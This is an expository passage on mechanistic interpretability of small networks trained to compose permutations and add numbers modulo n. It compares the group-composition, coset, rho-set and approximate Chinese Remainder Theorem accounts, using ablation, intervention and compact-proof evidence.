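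The coset account therefore still supports Chughtai and colleagues' conclusion that networks share a general method but differ in their particular circuits. However, it proposes a different method and so a different list of possible circuits. Some of the variation in S₆ is only a difference in labelling. S₆ has six subgroups that each keep one object fixed, and six "exceptional" subgroups that have the same structure but keep no object fixed. Relabelling the elements of S₆ can swap the two kinds without changing the multiplication table, so they are equivalent for a network that receives the permutations as arbitrary symbols.

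However, the coset account applies to fewer groups than GCR. Addition mod 113 has no useful subgroups, so networks trained on it cannot use exact cosets. If permutation networks use cosets and modular addition networks use rotations, then GCR is not the common algorithm for the two tasks.

### Measuring coset concentration

To check how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration C_H(f), where H is a subgroup and f is the list of a neuron's values. It measures how much the values vary within the cosets of H relative to how much they vary over the whole group. A neuron whose value never changes within a coset scores 0, and lower scores mean the values are closer to constant within cosets. A score below 1 means that sorting the permutations into cosets reduces the variance.

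The left and right inputs contribute separately to a neuron, so each has its own list of values to score. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, few enough to try all of them and keep the one with the lowest score. (The subgroup that contains only the identity has to be left out, because nothing can vary within a coset of one element.)

One neuron shows how the pattern develops. After 100,000 training steps, its left contributions had a variance of 5.23 and a score of 2.96 for F₂₀. It already responded strongly to one coset of F₂₀, but its values on the other cosets were still spread out. By 130,000 steps, the variance had grown to 9.06 and the score had fallen below 10⁻⁵, so nearly all the variation was between cosets. In a typical S₅ network, the median score across neurons dropped rapidly from about 1 to almost zero as the validation loss became small.

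In the 228 trained networks, over 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup. This threshold is lenient, since it requires only some reduction in variance and the search picks the best of many subgroups. Stronger evidence comes from the median S₅ network, where 104 of the 128 neurons scored below 10⁻⁵, which would be very unlikely unless the neurons were nearly constant on cosets.

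Stander and colleagues then removed neurons to see whether the coset neurons were responsible for the networks' answers. Removing every neuron that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, while the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent. Since so few neurons scored that high, this test removes very little. Stricter thresholds are more informative:

| Neurons removed from S₅ networks | Number removed in the median network | Effect on accuracy |
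|---|---|---|
| Score of 10⁻⁵ or more | 24 of 128 | At least three quarters of the networks still at 100% |
| Score of 10⁻⁷ or more | 42 of 128 | Median still 100%, but many networks collapse |

Many networks can therefore work without the neurons that fit the coset pattern least well. Stander and colleagues also removed the neurons with the lowest scores, which fit the pattern best, and found that these accounted for the largest part of each network's performance. However, GCR does not imply that networks should keep working without their best coset neurons, so the ablations show that these neurons matter, but not how the network uses them.

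### Changing the circuit

Stander and colleagues also altered the S₅ networks in ways that should break a coset circuit, or leave it intact, if they had understood it correctly. They averaged the results over 128 networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left contributions | 0% | 22.39 |
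| Reverse the sign of the right contributions | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Swapping the left and right embeddings reduces the networks to guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.8 per cent and a loss of 4.79. In a coset circuit, the left embedding records right cosets and the right embedding records left cosets, so the two are not interchangeable. But this is weak evidence for cosets, because the networks learn the two embedding tables separately and could represent left and right inputs differently under almost any algorithm.

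The sign changes are a more specific test, because the neuron in the worked example depends on its two contributions cancelling when the product is in its coset. If one contribution changes sign, the pre-activations on the diagonal become 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8 instead of 0. The neuron then fires for some products inside its coset, and the unembedding lowers the correct answer's score, which explains why the networks do much worse than guessing. If both contributions change sign, they still cancel on the diagonal, and the neuron fires in the cells where it was previously negative instead of those where it was positive. The loss in this case was unchanged to three digits, which suggests that the networks' neurons cover both sets of cells almost equally.

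Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lets a single neuron fire on both sides of the diagonal. The neuron then fires for every product outside its coset and for none inside it, which otherwise takes a pair of neurons. The mean loss fell by a factor of about five million, even though the networks had not been trained with the absolute value.

The noise tests check whether zero is the dividing line between "in the coset" and "not in the coset". Noise with a positive mean pushes silent neurons above zero, so they wrongly rule out the correct answer. Noise with a negative mean leaves most silent neurons silent and mainly weakens neurons that should fire. The positive noise did more damage, as the coset account predicts.

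All these results fit the coset account. But Wu and colleagues later found the same pattern in networks trained on addition mod 53, which has no useful subgroups, so the interventions do not show that cosets are the explanation.

### The evidence for GCR reconsidered

Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence for GCR, from the logits, the embedding and unembedding tables, the hidden neurons, and ablations. Stander and colleagues argue that coset circuits explain much of this evidence equally well, and report that they could not reproduce the rest.

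The logits correlate with characters because the network counts shared cosets. Two permutations share a coset for each object that they put in the same place. With the three cards from the GCR example, where the product is CAB, the counts are:

| Candidate c | Cards in the same place as in CAB | Standard character of abc⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| CAB (correct) | 3 | 2 |
| BAC, ACB or CBA | 1 | 0 |
| ABC or BCA | 0 | −1 |

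The count is always the character plus 1, including for five or six objects, so a network that counts shared cosets doesn't need to calculate a trace. Stander and colleagues derive a similar relation for other subgroups whose cosets involve only one nontrivial irrep. In S₅, this relation connects F₂₀ with one of the five-dimensional irreps.

The same mathematics explains why the weights concentrate on irreps. If a function on permutations depends only on where the permutation sends one object, its Fourier transform is zero except at the trivial and standard irreps. So a neuron that responds to these cosets will look like a standard-irrep neuron in the Fourier basis, regardless of how it uses that information.

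Chughtai and colleagues described the embeddings and unembedding as lookup tables for the matrices ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(c⁻¹). Stander and colleagues found no evidence of such a table, except for the sign irrep. The disagreement is partly about what counts as storing a matrix. Each of the 25 memberships is one entry of a permutation matrix, so a network that records them all contains the standard matrices in another basis. A researcher using a linear method will therefore find them, but this doesn't settle the more important question of whether the next layer uses them as matrices.

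Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, again except for the sign irrep. Comparing p and q shows how a network could compute the answer without doing so. A network that multiplied permutation matrices would add up five products to compute whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The coset neurons get the same information by subtracting one number from another and checking whether the result is zero.

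Stander and colleagues did not repeat all of the ablations. But removing the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons would also remove these coset memberships, so both accounts predict that the network would fail.

### What GCR does not predict

Stander and colleagues list four findings that they consider inconsistent with GCR or unexplained by it. The most direct is that the neurons' values are nearly constant on cosets. A neuron in a GCR network could use any combination of the entries of an irrep's matrices. Most combinations give many different values, and GCR doesn't explain why training would avoid them. For instance, a neuron could respond to the character of the standard irrep, which reaches its maximum only at the identity and so cannot be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element.

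Their second argument is that cosets and irreps do not correspond one to one. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, and S₁₂ has about 10.6 billion subgroups but only 77 irreps. The subgroup counts include conjugate copies, but even with each set of copies counted once, S₅ has 17 kinds of subgroup besides the identity and the full group. For most kinds, the cosets involve several irreps. For example, the cosets of a ten-element subgroup with the same structure as the symmetries of a pentagon involve both five-dimensional irreps equally. Stander and colleagues found neurons for this subgroup that used one of these irreps in some runs and the other in other runs. GCR treats these as two different circuits, although the neurons behave identically.

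The pentagon example is also awkward for the coset account. If a neuron only needed to distinguish cosets, it could mix all the irreps that those cosets involve, but each neuron concentrates on one. Its values on the different cosets make the other irreps cancel out. Stander and colleagues say that they cannot explain this, and suggest a link to training's tendency to widen the correct answer's lead over the others. GCR has a separate circuit for each irrep, so it fits this observation better than cosets do on their own.

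Their third finding comes from the unembedding. They compared the output weights of different neurons, which determine how much each neuron raises or lowers the score of every answer:

| Pairs of neurons | Mean correlation of output weights | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same coset | 0.814 | 0.445 |
| Conjugate subgroups | −0.002 | 0.222 |
| Baseline | −0.003 | 0.163 |

Neurons for the same coset usually have similar output weights (first row), as one would expect if they test the same thing. GCR doesn't explain this high correlation. Neurons for conjugate subgroups often use the same irrep, but their output weights are no more alike than the baseline (second row). This is at most weak evidence against GCR, because neurons that handle different entries of the same matrix would not need similar output weights either.

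Finally, Stander and colleagues call the improvement from the absolute value "a very strange property" that GCR does not predict. This is the weakest of the four arguments. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value removes the part of each neuron's output that is proportional to its input and doubles the rest. In a GCR network, the removed part would contain only terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b), which the algorithm does not use. The replacement could therefore also lower the loss of a network that multiplied matrices, provided it already answered correctly.

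Overall, the evidence favours cosets as the account of how the ReLU layer combines the inputs, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The main evidence is the values of the neurons' weights in the ordinary basis, which Chughtai and colleagues' tests did not cover. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether either accepted the coset account.

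### Observation and explanation

Stander and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. When researchers find a circuit in a larger network, they usually know that its parts affect one another, but have only observed that its activity correlates with a task on some set of inputs. More than one theory can fit such observations. Stander and colleagues began with the indisputable observation that parts of their network concentrated on particular irreps, but they still had to find out why. They write that they became confident in the coset circuit only after the interventions.

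Chughtai and colleagues had also intervened on their networks, but an experiment helps to choose between two explanations only if they predict different results. Deleting the standard ρ(ab) made their network do worse than guessing. Both algorithms need the deleted information, so this result could not show whether the network used matrix multiplication or coset membership.

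## A combined account tested by proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues studied the same kind of network on S₅ and concluded that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly, but that neither explains how the neurons combine to give the right answer. GCR allows a neuron to use any combination of an irrep's matrix entries, but does not explain what the ReLU does with that combination. The coset account requires a neuron's two contributions to cancel when the product is in its coset, but does not specify their sizes in other cases. Those sizes matter because a neuron that gave two places nearly the same value would barely fire for many products outside its coset, so it would do little to rule out wrong answers. The coset account also omits the constants that the network adds to its logits, which Wu and colleagues found to be large.

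They therefore looked at which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. They found that the combinations come from small sets of vectors, which they named ρ-sets.

### Five evenly spaced vectors

A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a group representation ρ only permute among themselves. One for S₅ can be built from the five vectors that have a 1 in one place and 0 in the other four. A rearrangement that moves an object from place 2 to place 4 turns the second vector into the fourth. Subtracting 1/5 from every entry removes the trivial irrep, so the first vector becomes v₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The five resulting vectors are evenly spaced around the origin in the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep, and the irrep's matrices still only permute them. For S₃, the same construction gives the three corners of an equilateral triangle.

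Wu and colleagues found these vectors by fitting each neuron's weights with the matrix entries of one irrep. For the standard irrep, this gives a 4 × 4 matrix of coefficients for each of the neuron's three lists of weights. Each matrix was close to rank one, so two vectors nearly determine all 16 coefficients. They then clustered the vectors from different neurons and found a few tight clusters, and the irrep's matrices moved the cluster centres onto one another.

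Apart from scaling, the left, right and output weights of each neuron are

$$l(x) = v^\top\rho(x)\,h, \qquad r(y) = -h^\top\rho(y)\,v', \qquad u(z) = -v^\top\rho(z)\,v'$$

Here v and v′ are members of the ρ-set, and h is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. The circuit has at least one neuron for every pair (v, v′), including pairs where v = v′. The combined strength of the neurons with a given pair is the same for every pair.

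The neuron that compared two places in Stander and colleagues' example has this form, with v = v₁, v′ = v₅ and h = (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4). If the right input moves the object in place 5 to place p, then ρ(y) turns v₅ into the vector for place p. If the left input moves the object in place q to place 1, then undoing it turns v₁ into the vector for place q. The entries of h sum to zero, so its dot product with each vector is h's entry for that place, and the pre-activation is again 2(q − p). The output weight is −0.8 for answers that move the object in place 5 to place 1, and +0.2 for all others.

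The ρ-set account adds that the other 24 neurons use the same five values, and that each neuron's output weights follow from its input weights. The coset account left both of these open. The sign irrep is the only exception to the formula, because a network can handle it with just two neurons and a constant for each answer.

### Why the correct answer scores highest

Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's contribution to the logit for z:

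$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{v,v'} v^\top\rho(z)\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^\top\rho(x)\,h - h^\top\rho(y)\,v'\big]$$

The inputs x and y appear inside the ReLU, but one can move them out by relabelling the terms. Replace v with ρ(x)v and v′ with ρ(y⁻¹)v′ everywhere. The matrices only permute the ρ-set, so the sum still runs over every pair once and its total does not change. The result is

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{v,v'} v^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[h^\top(v - v')\big]$$

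The score now depends only on the group element x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. This means that changing an input only reshuffles the scores among the candidate answers, so the correct answer leads by the same amount for all 14,400 inputs.

When z is the correct answer xy, the element x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, and the first factor in each term is the dot product of v and v′. This product is largest when v and v′ are the same vector, but then the ReLU is zero and the term subtracts nothing. For a wrong answer, some of the largest products usually come from pairs with a positive ReLU, which lowers the score. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the standard irrep and one of the five-dimensional irreps, no wrong answer can score higher than the correct one, whatever h is. For other irreps the argument is heuristic, and one has to calculate the scores to be sure.

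With h = (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4), the 25 neurons give the following scores. The last column has the scores that GCR would give with the standard irrep:

| Effect of x⁻¹zy⁻¹ on the five places | ρ-set circuit | GCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct answer) | 8 | 4 |
| Swaps places 1 and 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Swaps places 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Swaps places 1 and 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
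| Reverses the row | −4 | 0 |

Both methods rank the correct answer first, but GCR gives every swap the same score, while the ρ-set circuit gives lower scores to swaps between places with very different values. In this example, the standard character accounts for only about 53 per cent of the variance in the circuit's scores, even though the circuit contains no noise. This may partly explain why characters fitted the logits of permutation networks so loosely. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the loose fit to imperfect multiplication by the ReLUs.

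The two formulas are nevertheless similar. GCR's score is the trace of ρ(z⁻¹)ρ(x)ρ(y), and the ρ-set score equals the trace of ρ(z⁻¹)ρ(x)Zρ(y), where Z is a fixed matrix that depends on h and the ρ-set. If Z were the identity matrix, the two scores would be equal. Together, the neurons therefore produce a product of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues believed, but they do so by comparing places, as Stander and colleagues believed, without multiplying matrix entries one by one.

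### How the three descriptions are related

Each account attributes a property to a neuron's weights, viewed as a function that assigns a number to every group element g:

- The function is irrep-sparse if it is a combination of the matrix entries of a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed.
- It is coset-concentrated if it is constant on the cosets of some subgroup with more than one element, as Stander and colleagues observed.
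- It is a projected ρ-set function if it has the form hᵀρ(g)v for an irrep ρ, where some element other than the identity leaves v unchanged.

Wu and colleagues prove that a function has the third property exactly when it has the first two. A function of the form hᵀρ(g)v is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g), so it is irrep-sparse. It is also constant on cosets, because the elements that send v to the same vector form a coset. Conversely, a function that is constant on cosets is a sum of terms of the form hᵀρ(g)v, with one set of terms for each irrep that those cosets involve. If the function is also irrep-sparse, only the terms for one irrep remain, and these combine into a single term of the required form.

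Neither irrep sparsity nor coset concentration implies the other. The standard character, which peaks only at the identity, is irrep-sparse but not coset-concentrated. A function that takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 depending on where a permutation sends one object has both properties. Adding 1 to all five values leaves it constant on the same cosets, so it is still coset-concentrated, but it is no longer irrep-sparse because it now contains the trivial irrep as well as the standard one.

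For a single list of weights, then, the ρ-set description just combines the two earlier observations. Wu and colleagues discovered the relations between lists and between neurons: the shared vector h, the complete set of pairs, and the output weights that match the inputs. Those relations make the inputs drop out of the sum.

Later theoretical work supports part of this account. He et al. prove that, in networks with squared activations, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irrep with rank-one coefficients. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) also constructs solutions with rank-one coefficients, but it overstates the connection by calling this essentially equivalent to the ρ-set claim. Rank one gives the form hᵀρ(g)v but allows any vector v. For a faithful irrep of S₅, most vectors take 120 different positions as g varies, so a neuron built from one of them would generally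 not be constant on any useful coset. A further explanation is needed for why trained neurons end up with vectors that take only five or six positions.

### The sizes of the circuits

Wu and colleagues attribute the networks' tendency to learn standard rather than sign-standard to circuit size. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors in the irrep's ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for standard contains five vectors, so its circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. Sign-standard multiplies the standard matrices for odd permutations by −1, so its smallest ρ-set also contains the five opposite vectors, and its circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons.

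| Irrep of S₅ | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2 (special circuit) |
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

(Wu and colleagues give 12 for the second five-dimensional irrep in one of their lists, but their other list shows that it occurs with a 12-element subgroup, which has 10 cosets.)

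These sizes fit two of the facts well. The sign and standard irreps have the smallest circuits, and networks learn them most often. The six-dimensional irrep would need 400 neurons, more than three times the network's total, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned it. An irrep's dimension alone would not predict such a sharp cut-off.

The fit is looser in the middle of the table. Wu and colleagues state that ranking the irreps by ρ-set size gives the same order as ranking them by how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them. But those networks learned sign-standard and the two five-dimensional irreps about equally often, even though one of the three needs only 36 neurons and the others need 100. One of the networks also had sign, standard, sign-standard and a five-dimensional irrep as its four key irreps. Complete circuits for all four would take at least 163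 neurons, but the network had 128, so at least one of its circuits must have been incomplete or worked in some other way.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than ablations and interventions, so they adopted one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or one that guarantees a higher accuracy.

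Gross and colleagues developed the method on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. Running one on every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent over 151 networks. A proof that used a little knowledge of how the network works needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A proof based on a much fuller interpretation needed only about 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2 per cent because the interpretation treated parts of the network as slightly simpler than they are.

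A proof of this kind must hold in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe it as an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a network with whatever values would most harm its performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach partly because it can score an explanation from any source and measures accuracy and simplicity together.

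The score counts only the time needed to check the proof, not the effort of finding the explanation. In an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross also described the baseline that a useful proof must beat. Someone who doesn't understand a network at all can run it on half of the inputs and, if it gets them all right, guarantee an accuracy of at least 50 per cent with half the work of testing every input.

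For the group networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and a label for each neuron. The label specifies the neuron's irrep, its ρ-set and its vectors. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It checks that each proposed ρ-set really is one, that the neurons in each circuit share the same h, and that every pair of vectors has the same total strength.
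2. It builds an ideal network that follows the ρ-set formula exactly. Because of bi-equivariance, running this network on a single input is enough to find the correct answer's lead on all of them.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

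The guarantee is valid even if the labels are wrong, but bad labels produce an ideal network unlike the real one, which makes the limit in step 3 too large and lowers the guaranteed accuracy. The method is faster than running every input because step 3 uses the overall sizes of the weight differences instead of computing 120 separate logits for each input. Its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time for running every input grows with the cube.

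### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ from different random starting weights, each with 128 hidden neurons. Running a network on every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100 per cent to within rounding. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average of 50.4 per cent. Running the network on about a third of the inputs would take the same time and guarantee 34 per cent without any understanding of how the network works, so the verifier's average improvement over this baseline is modest.

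This average combines guarantees close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks with guarantees of 0 for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor results and found that many lacked the structure that the ρ-set account describes. In the 55 networks that had it, the mean guarantee was 91.7 per cent. Those 55 account for nearly all of the overall average, so the verifier guaranteed almost no accuracy for the other 45.

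The figure of 91.7 per cent measures how well the method works when the account applies, not how often the account succeeds. Wu and colleagues looked for deviations after seeing which guarantees had failed, which makes a high average among the remaining networks more likely. Even so, about ten of the 55 had guarantees below 95 per cent. Some of these low guarantees may come from the labelling, because the clustering step was fragile. Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the best result, but this does not weaken the guarantees, since each is valid however its labels were produced.

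Wu and colleagues also replaced all the weights in these 55 networks with those of the ideal network, and the loss fell in every case. This supports the account because it means the differences between the real and ideal weights were not helping the networks.

They also wrote a verifier for the coset account. It averages each neuron's weights over the cosets to build an ideal network, and assumes the worst case for everything the coset account leaves open. It guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. The correct answer led in the ideal networks, but by much less than the limit on how far the real logits could differ from the ideal ones. Removing the constants from the logits and retraining did not help.

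This result does not disprove the coset account. The neurons in a ρ-set circuit are coset neurons, so Stander and colleagues' main observation is correct in the networks that fit the ρ-set account. Wu and colleagues give a stricter version of the coset account that would guarantee perfect accuracy, but the trained networks do not meet its conditions closely enough. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating an informal explanation into a proof is itself informal, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh.

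Gross and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty with their transformers. They simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, each with only a small error. Because they didn't know how the errors combined, they had to assume the worst case, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. A proof can therefore fail because the explanation is wrong, because it is correct but incomplete, or because nobody has found a good way to bound the errors.

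### Networks that do not fit

The networks outside the ρ-set account deviate from it in two ways. In some, the vector h differs between neurons in the same circuit. Relabelling the terms of the sum then no longer removes the inputs, because the h inside each ReLU still depends on which neuron the term came from. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. Their different versions of h all lay in a two-dimensional plane, so they still had some regularity.

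Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, so the sum was incomplete. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as ReLU neurons approximate an integral in modular addition, but they did not test this.

Missing pairs were more common in other groups. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, and 100 on A₅, the even rearrangements of five. They found deviations in 48 per cent of the S₄ networks and 78 per cent of the A₅ networks, compared with 45 per cent for S₅. They link this to the size of the ρ-sets relative to the group, and note that S₅ is an unusually favourable case. Doubling the number of neurons in the A₅ networks made no significant difference.

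Modular addition is an extreme case because, when n is prime, each frequency moves a point on the circle to n different positions, so the smallest useful ρ-set has n members. A complete circuit for addition mod 53 would need 53² = 2,809 neurons for each frequency. The networks in these experiments are far smaller and use a single sum over phases instead of a double sum over pairs. The ρ-set account therefore reconciles the two explanations of permutation networks, but it does not give one algorithm for both permutations and modular addition.

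Every network that Wu and colleagues examined on S₅ was irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, even those they could not explain. The two earlier observations therefore hold for more networks than the account that combines them.

### Interventions and proofs as evidence

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on 128 networks trained on addition mod 53. These networks cannot be using a coset circuit, because 53 is prime, so interventions specific to cosets should have given different results:

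| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The changes in accuracy go in the same direction in almost every row. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss on addition mod 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The effects differ in size, but Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, so one cannot attribute the differences to the algorithm.

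The integration account of modular addition predicts the same outcome for the sign changes, which had seemed the most specific test of cosets. In this account, the phase of a neuron's output weights matches the sum of its two input phases. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution shifts that input's phase by 180 degrees. The output weights then point to the opposite side of the circle from the correct answer, which gets the lowest score instead of the highest. Reversing both contributions shifts the sum by 360 degrees, so the scores don't change.

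The interventions could have refuted the coset account, for example if reversing both signs had ruined the networks' accuracy. But passing them only weakly supported the account, because a different algorithm passes them too. Wu and colleagues conclude that proofs, by contrast, give strong evidence for an explanation when the guarantee is tight but only weak evidence against it when the guarantee is vacuous. They regard the two methods as complementary.

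A tight guarantee establishes that the network's logits are close enough to the ideal network's for its answers to be correct, but one could describe the same ideal network in terms of irreps, cosets or ρ-sets. The proof favours the ρ-set description because it is detailed enough to calculate the scores. The guarantee also covers only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried to extend the method to the loss, which also reflects how confident a network is in its answers, but could not obtain a meaningful bound.

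## The claim that all modular-addition networks share one algorithm

The ρ-set account needs far too many neurons to explain modular addition, and exact cosets cannot explain it when n is prime. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, McCracken and colleagues tried to connect the two tasks by loosening the definition of a coset until it also described the neurons in modular addition. They then argued that all their networks combine these looser cosets in the same way, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT).

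### The exact theorem

The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem splits arithmetic mod n into smaller calculations when n is a product of numbers with no common factors. Take n = 91, which is 7 × 13. To add 45 and 56 mod 91, one can work with the remainders alone:

| | Mod 7 | Mod 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 6 |
| 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 3 | 10 |

The thirteen numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 form a coset: 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87. The seven that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 form another coset: 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is in both, so it is the answer.

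McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to use this method whenever n could be factorised. Early results seemed to support this, because the networks favoured frequencies that divide n. But a network often learned only one such frequency, along with others that matched no exact coset, and neurons of both kinds behaved alike. They therefore looked for a description that would cover both kinds of neuron and also apply when n is prime.

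### Simple neurons

They began with a model of a single first-layer neuron. A simple neuron has one frequency f, and its pre-activation is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a-s_A)}{n}\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(b-s_B)}{n}\right)$$

The shifts s_A and s_B are the inputs at which the two waves peak. The neuron's output weights form a third wave, which peaks at the answer s_A + s_B. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to the input pair (s_A, s_B) and raises the score of that pair's sum the most.

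This formula does not multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, whereas in the clock algorithm, attention does some of that multiplication before the neurons receive their inputs. The formula is still compatible with the second-order polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their neurons, because the ReLU also creates products. It is also close to the neurons that Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention transformers, except that a and b can have different shifts.

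A simple neuron also resembles the neurons in the ρ-set account. Each of its waves is the dot product of a fixed vector with a rotated one, so the neuron needs only a projection of the rotation matrix. McCracken and colleagues use this to argue against the first step of GCR, which looks up complete matrices.

### Reordering the circle

Neurons with different frequencies look different when plotted against a. At a high frequency, the wave rises and falls many times between 0 and n − 1. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by reordering the values of a.

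If f and n have no common factor, there is a step size d for which fd leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Adding d to the input moves the wave forward by one nth of a turn, so the neuron follows a single smooth wave when the inputs are ordered 0, d, 2d, 3d, and so on. If f and n share a factor, several numbers land on the same point of the wave, and these numbers form an exact coset.

The moduli 66 and 67 show the difference at frequency 11. Since 11 divides 66, the wave depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6, and it takes just six positions. With 67, which is prime, every number has its own position. The step size is 61, because 11 × 61 = 671 is one more than 670, a multiple of 67. Adding 61 mod 67 is the same as subtracting 6, so neighbours in the new order differ by 6. A wave that peaks at 0 has these values:

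| Input a | n = 66 | n = 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.999 |

For n = 66, the numbers 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on form a coset, and the neuron cannot distinguish them. For n = 67, the value falls a little with each step, but the first few numbers are still nearly equivalent. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset:

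$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

The wave is positive for 33 inputs in both cases. For n = 66, these are three whole cosets, the numbers that leave remainder 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6. For n = 67, they are 0 and its sixteen nearest neighbours on each side.

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons fire only on approximate cosets. As they acknowledge in their proof, this follows almost immediately from the definition, because a wave is positive along an unbroken stretch of the reordered circle, and any such stretch counts as an approximate coset, whatever its length. The theorem by itself is therefore little evidence about trained networks. It assumes that neurons are simple, so most of the paper tests whether that is true of the neurons in trained networks.

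The parallel with exact cosets is also weaker for a whole neuron than for one wave. A coset neuron in a permutation network rules out its coset when it fires, but a simple neuron's firing rules out almost nothing unless one of the inputs is already known. On the 12-hour dial at frequency 1, with both shifts at zero, a simple neuron fires for five of the twelve pairs that add up to twelve o'clock and six of the twelve that add up to five o'clock. Its response is stronger for twelve o'clock, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.17 for five o'clock.

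### Combining the neurons

The network therefore needs a group of neurons with the same frequency and different shifts to identify the answer. If the shifts are spread evenly, the group's contribution to the score of c is roughly a multiple of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). That contribution is highest for the correct answer and only slightly lower for its neighbours in the reordered circle, so the group narrows the answer to an approximate coset.

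The correct answer has different neighbours at other frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies singles it out. This corresponds to finding the number that several cosets share in the exact theorem, except that the network adds up scores instead of excluding candidates outright.

The resulting formula is the same sum of cosines that ends the clock algorithm, so the aCRT's final step is not new. McCracken and colleagues present the aCRT as a template that different circuits can carry out. They compare it with breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of linked points, which is the same algorithm whether programmers implement it with a queue or a linked list. In the template, a network uses on the order of log n frequencies, and for each one it has sinusoidal neurons whose shifts pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.

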